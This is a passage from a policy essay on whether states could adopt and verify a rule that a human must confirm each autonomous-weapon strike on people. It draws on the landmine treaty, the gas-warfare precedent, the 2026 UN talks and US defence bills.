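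Russia has been the most open opponent of new rules. According to Løvold, who campaigns for a treaty, Russia blocked the agenda on the first day of November's review conference, and the head of its delegation reportedly said that Moscow had not authorised any negotiations. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026), a Reuters report, describes Russia repeatedly raising objections and proposing minor amendments.

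There is less evidence of what Russian forces do. The December strike on Kyiv with autonomously guided drones, for example, does not show how often Russian drones select individual people as targets, or what orders their users have.

Scharre points to Russia's nuclear forces as a sign that Russia will accept risky automation. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to look for signs of a nuclear attack and check whether the country's leaders were still responding. If they were not, it would pass launch authority to a fairly junior officer in a bunker. Russian officials said in 2018 that the system still worked. But even Perimeter leaves the launch to a person, so it is weak evidence that Russia would let drones choose which soldiers to kill.

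China's position is less clear. In a 2022 working paper for the treaty's experts, it called for a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons but described them very narrowly. Among other features, these weapons would have no human involvement throughout a mission and be impossible to stop once started. A drone that chose people to attack but could be recalled would fall outside that description, so China could support such a ban and still refuse a confirmation rule.

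Scharre cites Chen Hanghui, a scholar at the Chinese army's command college, who has suggested that war could reach a "singularity" at which machines fight too fast for people to make the decisions. Scharre writes that this would force commanders to hand over control. Chen may not welcome that outcome, and one scholar's hypothesis is weak evidence of what China's army plans to do.

China's leaders have accepted human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Scharre wrote in February 2024 that China had not promised to keep a person in those decisions. Later that year, Xi Jinping agreed with President Biden that humans should keep control of them, which Scharre told 80,000 Hours was a significant step. The agreement shows that a rival may accept a limit it also thinks wise for itself. But this limit is much easier to accept than one on infantry combat, because few governments want software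 to start a nuclear war.

Russian and Chinese planners can make the same competitive argument about the United States. In a January strategy memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment" (quoted in Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). Each government can therefore cite the others to justify refusing restraint, even if none has yet gained much from autonomous attacks on people. Activists quoted by the Associated Press say armies have used drones that strike targets independently in a few cases but have not adopted them widely.

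### The landmine precedent

Anti-personnel landmines are the closest precedent, because a mine is a very simple autonomous weapon that targets people. The 1997 Ottawa treaty bans mines designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person, but still allows a soldier to watch a path and set off a mine by hand. The treaty is close to a confirmation rule for mines, and the ICRC's 2026 proposal on autonomous weapons uses very similar wording.

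Campaigners for the treaty argued that anti-personnel mines had limited military value. In 1996 the ICRC published a study, commissioned from a retired British brigadier, of how armies had used these mines in 26 conflicts since 1940. It found no case in which they had played a major part in the outcome. Minefields delayed an enemy only if troops watched them and covered them with fire, and they were expensive to lay and maintain. The mines also killed soldiers of the side that laid them. The study concluded that the humanitarian harm far outweighed the limited military value, and dozens of military officers from several countries endorsed it.

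More than 160 states joined the treaty, but the United States, Russia and China never did. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania recommended leaving. They said that the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly, and that their forces needed the freedom to choose how to defend the alliance's eastern flank. Finland announced in April that it would leave too, citing the long-term threat from Russia, which uses mines and is not bound by the treaty. All five withdrawals had taken effect by the end of February 2026. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in the treaty.

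Supporters of a confirmation rule can fairly point out that most of the world's states gave up antipersonnel mines for more than 25 years although the strongest military powers kept them. Many had decided they could defend themselves without the mines. The withdrawals also don't prove the 1996 study wrong. The five governments acted on what they expected from a future war, and the ministers cited flexibility in their statement without estimating how much the mines would help. The governments also left to show Russia that they were ready to fight.

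Opponents can fairly infer that a one-sided limit is fragile for the countries that face the greatest danger. Poland and the Baltic states accepted the ban on anti-personnel mines when war seemed unlikely, then left once it seemed possible. The study is also open to challenge, because the ICRC was campaigning for a ban when it published the work and because armies can now watch minefields with cheap drones, which removes part of the expense. Russian minefields did much to slow Ukraine's 2023 offensive, but anti-tank mines, artillery and helicopters also played a part, so the value of the anti-personnel mines is hard to isolate.

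The comparison with mines has limits. Mines can maim children decades after a war, whereas a drone's battery runs out, so a ban on autonomous attacks may attract less public support. But armies had relied on mines for generations and had to replace them. Few armies yet depend on drones that choose people to attack, and they usually find it easier to give up a weapon before they have built a defence around it.

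### Reciprocity and a right to suspend the rule

A state could promise to follow the confirmation rule only against enemies that also follow it. Many governments that joined the 1925 ban on gas warfare similarly reserved the right to use gas against an enemy that used it first. The main armies in Europe did not use gas on one another's troops in the Second World War. Fear of retaliation was probably one reason, though gas was also awkward to use in a war of movement.

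Reciprocity can sustain the rule if the army that breaks it first suffers an additional penalty. Suppose that allies would cut off some of that army's weapons supplies, a loss of 2.5. In the case with the large advantage, an army that drops the rule first gains 2 without the penalty but loses 0.5 with it, so each army does best to keep the rule as long as the other does. If the enemy has already dropped the rule, the penalty no longer applies and the army does best to drop it too.

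This works only if each side can tell what the other is doing and the penalty is serious. Russia has fought in Ukraine for years under heavy sanctions, so the threat of a few more might do little to deter it. A mistaken accusation could also end restraint on both sides. A harder objection is that the rule protects civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers, who are not responsible for their government's violations. The law of war generally does not let an army stop protecting people because its enemy has.

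A right to suspend the rule would give a state more freedom, since it could stop requiring confirmation when it was losing, even if its enemy had followed the rule. The landmine treaty gives states no such right. A state can withdraw with six months' notice, but if it is at war when the six months end, it remains bound until the war is over. Ukraine still told the United Nations in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty. The five other states left before a war could keep them bound. A confirmation rule with no exit in wartime might likewise lead threatened states to leave early or never join.

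Every army might suspend the rule as soon as a serious war began. A treaty could limit this by requiring public reasons and an end date. American law already has a similar requirement. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress in writing within 30 days of waiving its directive on autonomous weapons. The notice must give the reason for the waiver, the weapon and how long the waiver is expected to last. It must be unclassified, but may have a secret annex. A treaty would need a much shorter deadline, because drones could attack many people in 30 days.

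Suspending the rule also works only if the army has weapons ready to use without confirmation. It would have to build the automatic mode and train units to use it in peacetime, and its neighbours would know it could quickly drop the rule. The ICRC's proposed ban on developing such weapons would reassure the neighbours more, but the army would be less able to respond if one of them cheated.

### Checking whether a human approved the strike

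Reciprocity depends on knowing whether the enemy still requires a person to approve each strike. A confirmation rule gives inspectors little to count. They can count missile silos, and members of the landmine treaty have destroyed more than 50 million stored mines, but a drone can carry the same camera and explosive whether or not it waits for approval. A software change can also remove the approval step after the inspectors leave.

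Scharre told 80,000 Hours that a commitment to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons is hard to verify because the evidence lies in a country's software and operations. Showing an inspector enough to prove compliance might also show an enemy how to defeat the system. Armies would have the same reason to hide their drones' software, which could show an enemy how to fool the target recognition.

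Banning the necessary hardware would be easier to verify but would reduce military effectiveness more. A drone needs a camera and a small computer to find people by itself, but it needs the same parts for terminal guidance. An army that gave up this hardware would lose its best way to operate under jamming while obeying the rule.

Some evidence would emerge during a war. An army could examine the software in captured drones or look for drones that attacked people after a long flight with no link. But a soldier who sees a drone dive at him through heavy jamming cannot tell whether software chose him or a pilot locked on before the link failed. Armies could also keep time-stamped records of each approval and show them to investigators afterwards. These would help an honest army rebut false accusations, but a dishonest army could forge them or leave out some strikes.

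Scharre also points out that a state does not need to verify that others keep a limit if it would keep that limit anyway. The United States gave up biological weapons, although some other countries probably have small secret programmes, because using such weapons would be too dangerous to its own side. A state would likewise keep a confirmation rule anyway wherever *G* is smaller than *M*, as it may be in a village full of civilians and friendly troops. A state would gain most from cheating on an emptied front under heavy jamming, where outsiders would also find cheating hardest to detect.

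### The UN talks after November 2026

A binding confirmation rule is still a long way off after the November conference. States have until 2028 to "elaborate" an instrument, the Associated Press reports, but they have not committed to making it binding. The 128 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text.

Løvold describes how the text became weaker. Early in the week, a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. Supporters then accepted an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" to win over Russia and the United States. By 3:30 on Saturday morning, after further Russian objections, the text no longer mentioned negotiation or "prohibitions and restrictions". The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, still called the result a "significant achievement". The instrument could in principle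 become a protocol later, but states that would not accept the word "restrictions" are unlikely to agree soon that a human must approve every strike on people.

More than 100 states wanted new law, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). Seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed negotiating a binding treaty within a year. The Guardian also reported that the convention has produced no new weapons law in 30 years.

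Some campaigners now want to negotiate elsewhere, as the governments behind the landmine treaty did after the same convention failed to ban mines. States that wanted a confirmation rule could then adopt one without Russia's consent. Scharre considers a ban on autonomous weapons meaningless without the major military powers. That seems too strong, since the landmine treaty suggests that a rule can change how its members fight even if others stay out. But a treaty without Russia, China and the United States would bind its members and not those three powers, which is what opponents fear. A country such as Brazil could accept that more easily than Estonia, which borders Russia.

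### The American defence bill for 2027

Congress has also stopped short of requiring confirmation. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the Senate's draft defence bill for fiscal 2027 would prohibit using AI or autonomous technology to apply lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". This repeats the standard in the Pentagon's directive. According to Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, whom Basumallik and colleagues cite, a human can meet that standard by assessing the surroundings and deciding to deploy the weapon. The draft would therefore seem to permit advance approval.

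The draft is much firmer about nuclear weapons. According to the Arms Control Association, it would categorically prohibit using autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate one. The senators who wrote it chose a flexible standard for strikes on people. They also included a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could eventually provide some of the missing evidence on how often autonomous weapons make mistakes.

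ARI, an American advocacy group on AI policy, made the proposal closest to a confirmation rule in the debate: a human operator should approve each target, with enough time and information to exercise real judgement. In *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*, ARI welcomed the Senate's safeguards but criticised the House draft for not strengthening human control. The House bill would require the Pentagon to update its directive and leave most of the details to officials. Tsotniashvili, an expert quoted by Small Wars Journal (2026), called the Senate provision a step forward but warned that without ways to hold people accountable, it might preserve only "the appearance of human control".

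Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, reported that the House passed its defense spending bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, a week after Democrats blocked the Senate's version. Most Democrats opposed the bills because of the war in Iran, not because of autonomous weapons.

The directive itself may also change, because President Trump ordered the Pentagon on 5 June to rewrite it, the Arms Control Association reports.
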